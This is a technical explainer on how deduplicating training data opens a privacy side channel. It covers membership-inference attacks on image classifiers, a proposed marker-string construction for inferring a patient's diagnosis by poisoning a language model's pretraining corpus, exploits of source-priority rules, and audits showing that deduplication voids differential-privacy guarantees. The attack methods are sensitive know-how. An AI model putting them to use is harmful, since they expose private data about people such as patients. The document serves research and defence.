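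Under keep-one, the attack depends on how the deduplicator handles chains of matches. The experiments used imagededup, an open-source library from the price-comparison company idealo, and idealo's *Finding duplicates* warns about this case. If image 2 matches images 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not match each other, the library's removal function may keep image 1, mark image 2 as a duplicate and then ignore image 2's other matches, so images 1 and 3 both stay. It may instead keep image 2 and remove the other two.

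In a hub with eight spokes, the first result would leave all eight planted images in place, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that the target was absent from the collection. If the function processed the nine images in random order, it would remove all the spokes only one time in nine, when the target came first. Debenedetti and colleagues report that a single image remained in their experiments when the target was present. A developer who joins matches into clusters and keeps one item per cluster would get the same result, but one who uses the library's removal function might not.

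### The experiment and its results

Debenedetti and colleagues chose 250 target images at random from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and made one to eight exact or near copies of each. Their training set combined these copies with a random half of the 50,000 images, so each target had an even chance of being included. They deduplicated this set with imagededup's default settings, which compare embeddings from MobileNetV3, a small pretrained network. The library's reference page for this method, idealo's *CNN*, lists the default threshold as 0.9. They then trained classifiers for 100 passes over the data.

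| Deduplication | Attack | Planted images per target | True positives at 0.1% false positives | True positives at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | LiRA | 0 | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| None | Truth Serum | 1 | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| None | Truth Serum | 8 | 30.5% | 6.3% |
| Delete-all, exact or approximate | LiRA | 0 | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Delete-all, exact or approximate | Truth Serum | 1 | 89.8% | 79.3% |
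| Delete-all, exact or approximate | Deduplication attack | 1 | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| Keep-one, exact | Truth Serum | 1 | 41.6% | 31.8% |
| Keep-one, exact | Deduplication attack | 1 | 45.6% | 40.9% |
| Keep-one, approximate | LiRA | 0 | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| Keep-one, approximate | Deduplication attack | 8 | 96.0% | 90.4% |

LiRA gained almost nothing from deduplication, since it plants nothing for the deduplicator to match. Truth Serum with one planted copy rose from 4.0% to 79.3% under delete-all, even though it was not designed with deduplication in mind. It tests the model's confidence in the correct label, which the planted copy also affects. If the ship was absent, the planted copy stays and lowers the model's confidence in "ship". If the ship was present, both images are removed, and the model recognizes the ship as it would any new photograph. Testing the wrong label directly adds another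 19 percentage points, so most of the total increase comes from the deduplicator.

Truth Serum fails on deduplicated data when more than one copy is planted, because deduplication removes exact copies. Its true-positive rate at a 0.01% false-positive rate fell to 0.0% under delete-all and 1.1% under exact keep-one.

The attack on exact keep-one reached 45.6% at the higher error rate, close to the theoretical limit of 50%. This is also the only case in which deduplication may not have helped the attacker. Without deduplication, Truth Serum reached 30.5% in this experiment, but Tramèr and colleagues reported 59% with the same dataset, number of planted copies and error rate. Their training setup may have made the models easier to attack. If 59% is the baseline, an attacker who can plant images would do better without deduplication than with exact keep-one. The results for delete-all and approximate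 keep-one are well above both baselines.

The figures at a 0.01% false positive rate are less certain than those at 0.1%. Each model gives about 125 tests on absent targets, so researchers have to pool at least 80 models to expect one false positive at a rate of one in 10,000. The gap between 98.0% and 6.3% is too large for this uncertainty to matter, but the gap between 40.9% and 31.8% could be less stable.

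Running 250 attacks at once put up to 2,000 planted images into a training set of about 25,000 others, which could have distorted the results. Tramèr and colleagues checked for this in a similar experiment of their own. They found about the same success rates with 50 targets as with 250, and attacking the 250 targets did not make other images easier to identify.

### Harder conditions

The experiments gave the attacker some advantages that a real one might lack. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) retested LiRA with fewer of these advantages on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. They trained their models with standard methods for reducing overfitting, such as stronger image alterations and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network). The attacker had to set the cutoff using only shadow models, and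 at most 10% of the candidate images were members. LiRA became much weaker and its positive results less reliable. The images it flagged at very low error rates also changed considerably between training runs.

The deduplication attack remains precise even when few candidates are members. If 1% of candidates are members, then at a true-positive rate of 98.0% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, about 99% of flagged images are members. If a badly set cutoff let through ten times as many false positives, that share would fall only to 91%. Truth Serum without deduplication has a true-positive rate of 6.3% at the same false-positive rate, so the same mistake would reduce its share from 86% to 39%.

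Methods against overfitting are a more serious obstacle. The attack works only if the model learns the wrong label of a planted image, and these methods make a model less likely to learn individual exceptions. A model that did not learn the planted label would look like one whose deduplicator had removed the image, which would produce false positives. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the model for 100 passes, which gave it many chances to learn each planted label.

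In Truth Serum, Tramèr and colleagues capped the loss that any one example could contribute during training. Planting one copy then helped the attacker only slightly, and planting more made the attack worse at low false-positive rates. A much tighter cap reduced LiRA nearly to chance, but it lowered the model's accuracy on new images from 91% to 87%, and planting copies could still triple the attacker's success. A cap would probably be less effective against the deduplication attack. In Truth Serum, the original has to outweigh several planted copies that contradict it, and the cap prevents this. After deduplication, the training set contains no contradiction, so the model only has to learn the planted label.

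### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs a copy of the target before the developer collects the data, so the attack cannot be used to discover unknown images. Membership alone can still be sensitive. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a medical trial, where knowing that someone took part may reveal their diagnosis.

An attack on exact deduplication requires the attacker's copy to be identical to the developer's, but approximate deduplication should allow some difference. Tramèr and colleagues tested Truth Serum with an attacker who had only a similar-looking image, and the true-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. The deduplication attack has no equivalent test, but its tolerance can be estimated geometrically. If the attacker's version has similarity s to the real target, and the spokes have similarity a to that version, then each spoke has similarity a × s to the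 real target, assuming the difference between the two versions is unrelated to the directions of the spokes. At a threshold of 0.9, the attack needs a × s to be at least 0.9 and a² to be below 0.9, which is possible only if s is above about 0.95. A slightly cropped or recompressed photograph might qualify, but another photograph of the same ship probably wouldn't.

A positive result also doesn't prove that the developer had the exact image. Any other image within the threshold has the same effect on a single planted copy, as does a copy planted by a second attacker with the same target. The attacker learns only that the collection contained something similar enough, as with the near-copies of news articles that Liu and colleagues studied.

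The attacker also has to get mislabelled images into the data. A developer can't inspect millions of images by hand, but might use a program to remove identical images that have conflicting labels. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this would not close the side channel, because the program would treat the planted image differently depending on whether the original is in the data. They also suggest that in some settings an attacker could use poisoning methods that don't require wrong labels, but they did not test this.

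Training on a random sample of the deduplicated data would give some protection against a single planted copy, but less against eight. If the developer kept a random half, a single copy would be left out 50% of the time, but eight copies would be reduced to one or none only 3.5% of the time.

Finally, hub and spokes requires a fairly good guess of the threshold. If the attacker builds the spokes for a guessed threshold and the developer uses a different one, the attack works when

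guess² < real threshold ≤ guess

If the real threshold is above the guess, the spokes are not similar enough to the target to count as its duplicates, so they all stay whether or not the target is in the dataset. If the real threshold is at or below guess², the spokes are duplicates of each other, and the deduplicator removes most of them in either case. For a real threshold of 0.9, any guess from 0.9 to just under 0.949 works, so it is safer to guess slightly high. The range narrows as the threshold rises, and at 0.98 the guess has to be between 0.98 and 0.99.

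In practice, the attack also worked when the guessed threshold was slightly too low. When the guess was off by up to 2% in either direction, an average of six planted images remained if the target was absent and only one if it was present. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that developers can't defend against the attack by randomizing the threshold. Their evidence supports this for small variations. Randomizing over a much wider range would make many guesses fail, but the developer would sometimes keep many near-copies and sometimes delete many images that are not duplicates.

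Debenedetti and colleagues suggest several ways to guess the similarity threshold. An attacker can try the default settings of a standard library, since many developers use them. An attacker can also test different thresholds on sample data to see which ones separate duplicates from other images. The researchers consider thresholds below 0.8 unlikely, since they would remove too many images that are not duplicates. If a developer uses the same process for several training sets, the attacker can plant pairs of images at different similarities in one set, test which pairs lost a member, and use the results to attack the next set.

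An attacker who knows nothing about the deduplicator can plant a single exact copy with the wrong label. This is the best choice against exact delete-all, approximate delete-all and exact keep-one deduplication. In the remaining case, approximate keep-one, it still works about half the time, whereas a hub-and-spokes attack with a bad guess fails completely.

Training shadow models also takes compute, but attackers may not need many. Tramèr and colleagues found that with enough planted copies, a single cutoff for all images worked nearly as well as 128 shadow models. With 16 copies per target, the single cutoff identified 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.1% of members when they planted nothing. The deduplication attack also relies on wrong labels that greatly shift the model's confidence, so it could probably use a single cutoff too.

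### Whether to deduplicate anyway

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication. They argue that leaving repeated data in a training set poses far worse privacy risks than the leak deduplication creates, and that differentially private training protects repeated records poorly. They call the result an unfortunate trade-off and hope other researchers will find ways to deduplicate without creating a side channel.

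Their experiments did not measure this trade-off, because they compared attacks on individual targets without testing how much the same models would have leaked from naturally occurring duplicates. The case for deduplication rests mainly on studies of language models, such as those by Lee and colleagues and by Kandpal and colleagues. The recommendation is still reasonable, because the two risks differ in who can exploit them and what they expose. Anyone who prompts a model may receive text that it memorized from repeated data. An attacker exploiting deduplication must choose a target in advance, have a copy of it and plant data, and learns only whether the target or something very similar was in the dataset.

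Developers can also choose which side channel to accept. Exact keep-one leaked the least of the deduplication methods in the experiment, because one planted copy works only half the time and more copies don't help. But it doesn't remove near-copies, which Shilov and colleagues found help language models memorize a passage. Removing near-copies too allows an attacker to use hub and spokes.

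## Whether the attack carries over to text

A page of text has no label for an attacker to falsify. If the attacker plants an exact copy of a page, the model has nothing new to learn from it, so nothing in the model shows whether the deduplicator removed the copy. The planted text therefore has to match the target closely enough to trigger a deletion and contain something that the target doesn't. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a way to do this against tools that delete repeated passages. It would reveal more than membership, because an attacker who knows all but one word of a text, such as the diagnosis on a medical form, could infer the missing word. They report no experiment, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published test of the attack on a language model.

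### Inferring one unknown word

Suppose a corpus contains the line "Patient Anna Hale asthma next visit June", and an attacker knows every word except the diagnosis. To keep the example short, let each word be one token, and let the deduplicator delete every run of four tokens that occurs more than once. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker chooses two marker words that don't occur together elsewhere and publishes four strings. With the markers "copper" and "walrus", the strings for asthma are:

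| Planted string | Run that also occurs in the form if the guess is right | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| copper Patient Anna Hale asthma walrus | Patient Anna Hale asthma | copper walrus |
| copper Anna Hale asthma next walrus | Anna Hale asthma next | copper walrus |
| copper Hale asthma next visit walrus | Hale asthma next visit | copper walrus |
| copper asthma next visit June walrus | asthma next visit June | copper walrus |

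If Hale has asthma, the tool deletes all four runs, and the markers end up next to each other. The model then trains on "copper walrus" four times. The phrase is only two tokens long, so the tool does not delete it as a repeat. If Hale has diabetes instead, the planted strings share at most three words in a row with the form or with each other, so all four stay whole, and "copper" never comes directly before "walrus".

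The attacker plants a family of strings like this for every candidate diagnosis and gives each family its own markers. Only the family with the right diagnosis collapses. After training, the attacker measures the model's loss on each pair of markers, and the pair with the lowest loss indicates the diagnosis. The model doesn't have to memorize Hale's form, or even train on it. Under delete-all, the four runs cover the whole line, so the tool removes the line too.

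At the common threshold of 50 tokens, a run containing the unknown token can start in 50 places. The full construction therefore takes 50 strings for each candidate, or 1,000 for 20 possible diagnoses, and the attacker has to know the 49 tokens on each side of the unknown token. Each string has at most 99 tokens, because the two markers together must be shorter than 50. The whole attack adds fewer than 100,000 tokens to a corpus of trillions.

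An attacker could trigger the deletion with just one string per candidate, and would need 49 known tokens on only one side. The other 49 strings make the model train on the joined markers 50 times instead of once. The attacker can't get the same effect by repeating one string, because the tool would delete the copies whether or not the guess was right.

The known words also have to be specific to the patient. In the example, "asthma next visit June" does not include Hale's name, so any other asthma patient's form with a June appointment would trigger the same deletion. On a standard form, many of the 50-token runs around a diagnosis could also appear on other patients' forms.

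The match must also be exact, which is harder for long passages. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up twelve passages from novels in an open training corpus, extending each from 6 to 40 words. For most passages, the number of copies found stayed the same as the passage grew. For a minority, it fell sharply after about 25 words, where copies of the book began to differ in formatting. Fifty tokens of English are usually 35 to 40 words, so an attacker whose copy of the form had different line breaks or quotation marks could easily fail to match it.

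### The closest experiments

Several studies have tested parts of the attack on language models. Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text with secrets planted in it. Their attacker knew the words before a secret and ranked a million possible values by the model's loss, much as the attacker here would rank pairs of markers. In one version, the attacker also chose the words before the secret. Their attack exploits the model's memorization and doesn't involve a deduplicator.

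In their study of near-copies of news articles, Liu and colleagues ran a deduplicator and retrained, but they had no attacker and they fine-tuned an existing model. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) planted text to make membership tests give wrong answers about a chosen target, and pushed existing tests well below random guessing. Planted text can therefore control the result of a membership test on a language model, but no one has yet tested whether a deduplicator's deletions can control it in a way that reveals the target.

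### What substring tools delete

The construction assumes that deduplication deletes every copy of a duplicate. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a large pipeline whose substring step does this to repeated passages, although its MinHash step keeps one copy of each duplicated document.

The attack also depends on how the duplicated passage is removed, and *RefinedWeb* describes several methods. Cutting the passage out joins the markers, as the attack requires. Masking leaves the passage in place but excludes it from the loss, so the markers stay apart. Another method drops any document in which more than 20% of the text is duplicated, which would remove the markers too. An attacker could avoid this by putting each string on a page of more than 250 tokens.

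More recent pipelines are less favourable to the attack. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tested removing repeated 50-token passages but chose a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already processed. Deduplication with a Bloom filter normally keeps the first copy of a text. Reflection's deduplication process for Beam compares only whole documents. The *Olmo 3* pipeline still removes repeated passages, but it keeps at least one copy of each.

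Keeping one occurrence would weaken the construction without defeating it. Suppose the tool keeps whichever copy comes first, and the attacker's 50 strings are on separate pages in random order. Only the strings that come after the form lose their middles. On average, 25 of the 50 do, and the chance that none do is one in 51. The strings resemble the spokes in the image attack because each one matches the target but not the others.

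Dividing the corpus is a bigger obstacle. The Olmo 3 team split its data into 57 parts and searched for repeated passages within each part. If the team assigned pages to parts at random, a planted string would have a one in 57 chance of being compared with the form. With the keep-one rule also applied, 50 strings would produce an average of 0.4 joined markers. The attacker could plant more, since Olmo 3's threshold is 500 bytes and a run of that length can start in almost 500 places. That would raise the average to about four, but 20 diagnoses would require nearly 10,000 strings.

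The planted strings also have to survive whole-page deduplication, which comes first in both pipelines. If each string were a separate page with markers of the maximum length, strings one token apart would share 86 of their 104 distinct five-token runs, a similarity of 0.83. MinHash at the usual threshold of 0.8 would then chain all 50 pages into one cluster and keep a single page, whatever the diagnosis. Surrounding each string with different text would prevent this. It would also help when Olmo 3 removes short pieces of text between two repeated passages, which would delete the markers if the attacker placed the strings one after another.

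### Whole pages and source priority

A tool that compares whole pages can't reveal one word on a page, because changing one word hardly affects the similarity of two long pages. Planted pages for all 20 diagnoses would therefore match the form equally well. The membership attack on images does have a counterpart for text. The attacker would publish a near-copy of the target page with an invented passage, and later test whether the model had learned the passage.

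Hub and spokes should be easier to build in text than in images, because it takes no neural network. Suppose the attacker makes twelve versions of a page and replaces a different twelfth of the text in each, with its own invented passage. Ignoring a few runs at the edges of the replaced text, each version has these similarities:

- to the target: (11/12) / (13/12) = 11/13 ≈ 0.85
- to any other version: (10/12) / (14/12) = 10/14 ≈ 0.71

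A threshold of 0.8 lies between the two similarities, so the versions match the target but not each other, as hub and spokes requires. This follows from the definition of Jaccard similarity, but nobody has reported trying it.

With a source-priority rule, the attacker may not need spokes. The 50% limit on a single planted copy under keep-one assumes a random choice of which copy to keep. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a fixed order of preference instead. When two documents match, Reflection removes the lower-ranked one according to source priority, document quality and a deterministic rule for ties. Nobody has tested an attack on this rule, but its effects on a planted copy can be worked out:

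| | Target absent | Target present |
|---|---|---|
| Planted copy ranks lower | Planted copy stays | Planted copy goes, target stays |
| Planted copy ranks higher | Planted copy stays | Planted copy stays, target goes |

A planted copy from a lower-ranked source disappears every time the target is present, so the 50% limit no longer applies. An attacker learns nothing from a planted copy from a higher-ranked source, but it displaces the target, so an attacker could use it to remove a text or replace it with an altered version.

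An outsider would have to guess Reflection's priorities. An ordinary web page probably ranks below a document in a curated collection, so an attacker who publishes on the web may well be in the favourable position when the target is, say, a scientific paper. If both pages come from the same source, the higher-quality copy is kept, and the attacker can make the planted page slightly worse. Keeping the better copy makes sense for training, but by this reasoning it gives an attacker a more reliable signal than a random choice would.

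Timing could play the same role in Olmo 3, whose MinHash step keeps the most recently crawled page in each cluster. If the attacker takes the planted page offline after one crawl, while crawlers continue to revisit the target, the target will be newer and the step will remove the planted page. If the planted page stays online, it may be the newer one, and the step would then keep it instead of the target.

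The deduplicator must also compare the planted page with the target. Reflection looks for duplicates within each source and across the whole mixture, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* describes deduplicating all its sources together, so a planted page could match a target in any source. The Olmo 3 team ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of its corpus, so a single planted page would have about a 3% chance of landing in the same part as its target if the division was random. A developer who deduplicated each crawl separately would compare the two pages only if the same crawl had collected both.

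The planted page could also disappear for other reasons, giving the attacker a false positive. Reflection accepts some false matches for speed, and in highly repetitive clusters it sometimes removes documents by rank without checking the edit distance. A more common reason would be selection after deduplication. Debenedetti and colleagues assume that the developer trains on everything that remains, but the Olmo 3 team used only 3.15 billion of its 9.67 billion deduplicated web documents. Selection favours pages with high quality scores, so against a rule like Reflection's, the planted page would have to score worse than the target but still well enough to be selected for training.

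### Whether the model would show it

Even if the deduplicator behaves as the attacker hopes, the model has to learn the planted text well enough for a test to detect it. The image classifiers made 100 passes over their training data. Reflection made an average of 1.51 passes over English web text and 0.71 over text in other languages, so it never used some of that text. At 1.51 passes, a model would train on an invented passage from a single page once or twice, and on 50 pairs of joined markers about 75 times in total.

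Evidence from ordinary sentences suggests that 75 times may be too few. Nik Khah took sentences from the middle of well-known novels, counted their copies in the training data of OLMo-2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and compared the model's loss on them with its loss on sentences absent from the data. Most of the absent sentences differed from a real one by a single word.

| Copies in the training data | AUC |
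|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median 1,192 | 0.83 |

The AUC rose with the number of copies only when the sentences were famous, and for those the effect of repetition is hard to separate from the effect of fame. Nik Khah then ran the same 747 sentences through models from two families trained on different corpora. The family whose corpus had more copies of a sentence tended to have lower loss on it, but the correlation was only −0.08 for models of about seven billion parameters and no stronger at about thirteen billion.

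Much higher scores, such as those that Zaree and colleagues report for code, are probably due in large part to differences between the texts. Such differences can easily raise a score. With Nik Khah's famous lines, replacing the one-word edits with newly written sentences in a different style raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.94, although the model and the famous lines stayed the same.

Markers should be easier to detect than sentences from *Moby-Dick*, because the attacker can choose word sequences that a model would otherwise be unlikely to predict. Shilov and colleagues detected invented passages from ten copies with an AUC of 0.90, though they trained on only 100 books. The signal from 50 or 75 copies in a full pretraining corpus probably falls between these results, but that range is too wide to tell whether the attack would work.

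The markers do have an advantage over a simpler attack, in which the attacker puts each diagnosis into Hale's form and picks the version with the lowest loss. In more than 90% of Nik Khah's pairs, the original sentence had lower loss than the version with one word changed. The gap was about the same whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times, so it came from the author's choice of words, not memorization. The simpler attack would therefore tend to pick whichever diagnosis sounded most natural. Markers avoid this bias because the attacker can choose ones unrelated to the diagnoses.

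However, the model trains on both markers 50 times even in the families with wrong diagnoses, with part of the form between them, so the construction does not compare seen text with unseen text. Once the prompt includes the first words of the second marker, the model may predict the rest about equally well in every family. Most of the useful signal is then likely to be in the first token or two of the second marker, and a standard membership test could hide it by averaging the loss over the whole string.

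Under delete-all, the attacker could also look for the diagnosis whose strings were deleted. The model would have trained on 50 strings for each wrong diagnosis and none for the right one, so the right one might have the lowest probability after "Patient Anna Hale". This is closer to the image attack, which tests for the absence of a planted label, but absence is harder to detect in text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Weren’t Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted every n-gram of chosen texts from a training set and retrained from scratch. The retrained model still completed many of those texts word for word.

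### An experiment that would settle it

A researcher could answer half of the question without training a model. They could write 1,000 fictional patient forms, give each a diagnosis chosen at random from a list of 20, and add the forms to an open web corpus along with 1,000 planted strings per form. The planted text would be at most 99 million tokens, about 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. They would then deduplicate one copy of the corpus with a delete-all substring tool and another with Olmo 3's procedure, and leave a third unchanged as a control. Counting the joined markers would show how often each procedure gives the attacker anything to detect.

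The other half requires pretraining a model from scratch on each version of the corpus, for one or two passes, and letting the attacker guess every diagnosis. Random guessing would get about 50 of the 1,000 right. The attacker in the control condition should be allowed to use the best available poisoning attack, since the side channel is only what deduplication adds to that. If deduplication raised the score from near 50 to several hundred, the attack would carry over to text. If the markers were joined but the score did not rise, the obstacle would be that the model memorizes too little. The researcher should then repeat the test with larger models and more passes before ruling the attack out.

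Whole-page deduplication needs a separate test with 2,000 target pages, a random half of which are in the corpus. The 1,000 absent pages would be just enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Three runs would show whether source priority removes the 50% limit: one with a random choice of which copy to keep, one with the planted copy ranked below the target, and one with it ranked above.

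## Deduplication before differentially private training

The attacks described so far work because planted records change the model, and differentially private training limits how much any one record can change it. Debenedetti and colleagues found, in tests on image classifiers, that deduplicating the data first can invalidate this guarantee, although some researchers had recommended the combination. When the stated epsilon was 1, they put the true epsilon for deduplication and training together at 7.5 or more. The training algorithm worked correctly, but its guarantee applies only to the deduplicated dataset it received.

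### How private training works

The standard algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss on that example fastest, and how steeply it would rise. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the average gradient, which lowers the loss. DP-SGD adds two operations. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C, and it adds random Gaussian noise to the sum. For parameters θ, learning rate λ and a batch B, one update is

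θ ← θ − (λ / |B|) · (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

where the noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction. Because of the clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. This is the sensitivity of the update, and the developer sets σ so that the noise hides a change of that size.

Google used large batches to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). The noise added in training has a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping limit, which is enough to obscure one example. Each update averages about 518,000 examples, so the noise has little effect on its overall direction.

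Training repeats this step many times (100,000 for VaultGemma), and every update leaks a little information. Composition theorems bound the total. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding up the epsilons of the individual steps can produce a total far above 10,000 for an accurate network. More careful accounting uses the known shape of the noise and the random choice of batches, and can prove an epsilon below 10 for the same training run.

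Nothing done to the finished model can weaken the privacy guarantee unless someone goes back to the data. This protection does not extend to steps taken before training. The proof compares two datasets that differ in one record when DP-SGD receives them. If an earlier step has turned a one-record difference into a difference of hundreds, the proof no longer covers the original pair.

### One record before, 256 after

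In a hub-and-spokes attack with 256 planted images, keep-one deduplication keeps all 256 if the target is absent but only a single image if the target is present. Removing the target from the collected data therefore adds about 256 records to the training data.

Differential privacy does give some protection when several records change, called group privacy. It follows from applying the definition repeatedly. Each changed record multiplies the probability by another e^ε and adds another δ, so for two datasets that differ in k records,

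Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the last term exceeds 1 once k reaches 13. From then on, the inequality places no limit on the probability, which can never exceed 1 anyway. A calculation specific to Gaussian noise gives a tighter bound, but its epsilon for 256 records is still above 2,000.

These figures are upper bounds, and the leakage from a real attack might be far lower. To measure the actual leakage, Debenedetti and colleagues ran an audit, in which they attacked a private training process and calculated the smallest epsilon consistent with the attack's success.

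### The audit

The researchers picked one CIFAR-10 image at random as the target, added 256 near-duplicates of it to the training set, and deduplicated the set with imagededup's default settings. They then trained 128 models with DP-SGD on data that had either included or lacked the target before deduplication, using a leading recipe for private image classifiers with batches of 4,096 images. They repeated this for stated epsilons between 0.5 and 6, with δ fixed at 0.00001, and each time tested whether the model had learned the planted images.

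For stated epsilons of 1, 1.5 and 3, the audit gave lower bounds on the actual epsilon of 7.5, 17 and 22. Clipping limits the effect of each planted image separately, but 256 images with the same wrong label can still have a large combined effect on the model.

A single target is enough for this conclusion because differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, and one failing pair refutes the guarantee. The result doesn't show how much an ordinary image would leak if nobody had planted anything.

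### From error rates to epsilon

Rearranging the limit that differential privacy sets on an attacker's true-positive rate gives a lower bound on epsilon:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

The auditor can't measure either rate exactly and has to use cautious estimates. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes on 128 models trained with the target and 128 trained without it. Zero errors in 128 trials is still compatible with a small error rate, and the standard 95% confidence interval puts the upper limit at 2.8%. The bound is then

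ε ≥ ln((1 − 0.028 − 0.00001) / 0.028) ≈ 3.5

Counting errors over this many models cannot show an epsilon of 22, even if the attack makes none. Showing it would require a false-positive rate below one in 3.5 billion, and the auditor would have to train more than ten billion models to confirm that rate.

Debenedetti and colleagues say only that they follow earlier work on auditing. The method that makes their figures possible is the one Nasr and colleagues describe, and the two papers have four authors in common. It assumes that the attacker's errors follow the pattern that Gaussian noise would produce. Under this assumption, telling the two kinds of model apart is as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single number came from, when both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are a distance μ apart. The auditor uses the error rates to put a lower limit on μ:

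μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-negative rate)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With both rates at 2.8%, μ is at least 1.9 + 1.9 = 3.8. Another formula links μ to epsilon:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

For μ = 3.8 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian assumption gives an epsilon of about 23 for a flawless attack, while counting gives 3.5 for the same attack. A published bound of 22 is close to the maximum that an experiment of this size could show, so the true value may be higher.

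The Gaussian assumption lets an auditor infer rare events from common ones, because a few measurements of a bell curve are enough to estimate its tails. When Nasr and colleagues tested this on a case where they knew the right answer, counting took 100 million observations to get close to it, and the Gaussian method took 1,000. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) uses the same conversion.

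The assumption is reasonable here because DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise regardless of any earlier deduplication. But it is only approximate, because each batch contains a random number of the planted images, which distorts the curves. Nasr and colleagues warn that a purely Gaussian analysis of DP-SGD can misestimate the privacy loss. For a full training run, they prefer a numerical method that accounts for the random batches.

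The main conclusion probably survives without the assumption. If Debenedetti and colleagues used the Gaussian formula, anyone can run it backwards to find the error rates behind each published figure, and then apply the counting formula to those rates:

| Stated epsilon | Published lower bound | Lower bound from counting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | at least 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 17 | at least 2.7 |
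| 3 | 22 | at least 3.4 |

Every figure in the last column exceeds the stated epsilon, so the guarantee fails whether or not the Gaussian assumption holds. The assumption affects only the size of the excess.

### A bound for the whole pipeline

The audit shows that a developer can't quote DP-SGD's epsilon for a process that begins with deduplication. To find a figure the developer could quote instead, Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, leave the preprocessing unchanged and calculate how much it adds to the privacy loss.

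Their calculation starts with two numbers that describe how sensitive a preprocessing step is. Δ∞ is the largest number of other records that the step can treat differently when one record in the dataset changes, and Δ₂ is the furthest that any of them can move. Each record is a vector of length at most 1, and deleting it counts as moving it a distance of 1. Filling in missing survey answers with the average, for example, affects every record that has a gap but moves each one very little. Deduplication usually affects few records, but it moves each one a distance of 1 by deleting it.

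They measure privacy with Rényi differential privacy, a variant that is convenient for adding up the cost of many steps. Where the ordinary definition limits the ratio between an output's probabilities under two datasets, the Rényi version limits an average of that ratio raised to a power α:

D_α(P ‖ R) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[(P(x) / R(x))^α], with x drawn from R

P and R are the output distributions for two datasets that differ in one record, and ε(α) is the limit on D_α. A larger α gives more weight to the outputs that would reveal the most.

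Hu and colleagues add a version called smooth Rényi differential privacy. It compares datasets that may differ in every record, as long as the distances between matching records total at most τ. Moving 100 records by 0.01 each gives τ = 1, the same as moving one record by 1. The limit is ε̃(α, τ), which decreases as τ decreases.

Their main theorem combines these pieces. Take two datasets that differ in one record, and preprocess each. The results may differ in many places, so the proof builds a third dataset between them. This dataset differs from one result in a single record, which the ordinary limit covers. It differs from the other result by a total distance of at most Δ₂ × Δ∞, which the smooth limit covers. Joining the two comparisons gives a limit ε̂ for the whole pipeline, equal to the larger of

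(αc₁ − 1)/(c₁(α − 1)) · ε̃(αc₁, Δ₂Δ∞) + ε((αc₁ − 1)/(c₁ − 1))

and

(αc₂ − 1)/(c₂(α − 1)) · ε(αc₂) + ε̃((αc₂ − 1)/(c₂ − 1), Δ₂Δ∞)

The comparison has to hold in both directions, so there are two expressions. The constants c₁ and c₂ can be any numbers above 1, and the developer picks the values that give the smallest result. The pipeline's privacy loss is roughly the loss from changing one record plus the loss from moving the others by a total of Δ₂Δ∞.

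### The bound for deduplication

Hu and colleagues analyse a simple form of deduplication. A group of records counts as a cluster if all lie within a distance η of its centre and no other record lies within 3η. The deduplicator keeps the centre and deletes the rest. Each deletion counts as 1, so Δ₂ = 1. Δ∞ is twice the size of the largest cluster, because replacing a record can break up one cluster and create another. If neighbouring datasets instead differ by the addition or removal of one record, Δ∞ is the size of the largest cluster.

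The paper gives explicit bounds for several private algorithms. Full-batch gradient descent with noise is the closest to DP-SGD among those with a usable result for deduplication. Without preprocessing, its Rényi cost is 2αε². After deduplication with Δ∞ = p, the bound is

1.05αε² · (4 + p²)

With p = 10, the privacy loss is about 55 times as high, and a developer would need about seven times as much noise to restore the original guarantee. With p = 100, the developer would need over 70 times as much noise.

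The smooth definition helps little with deduplication. The group privacy bound for Gaussian noise also grows with the square of the number of records, and deleting a record is too large a change for smoothness to matter. The definition is more useful for steps that change records slightly without deleting them, such as quantization. Quantization moves each record in a cluster to the cluster's average, which replaces p² in the bound with η²p². With η = 0.01 and p = 100, the developer needs only about 1.6 times as much noise.

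The paper's summary of its bounds also lists no bound for deduplication followed by DP-SGD with randomly sampled batches, which is how VaultGemma and the audited classifiers were trained. It covers a version that goes through the records in order, but only for convex losses, and the loss of a neural network such as a language model isn't convex.

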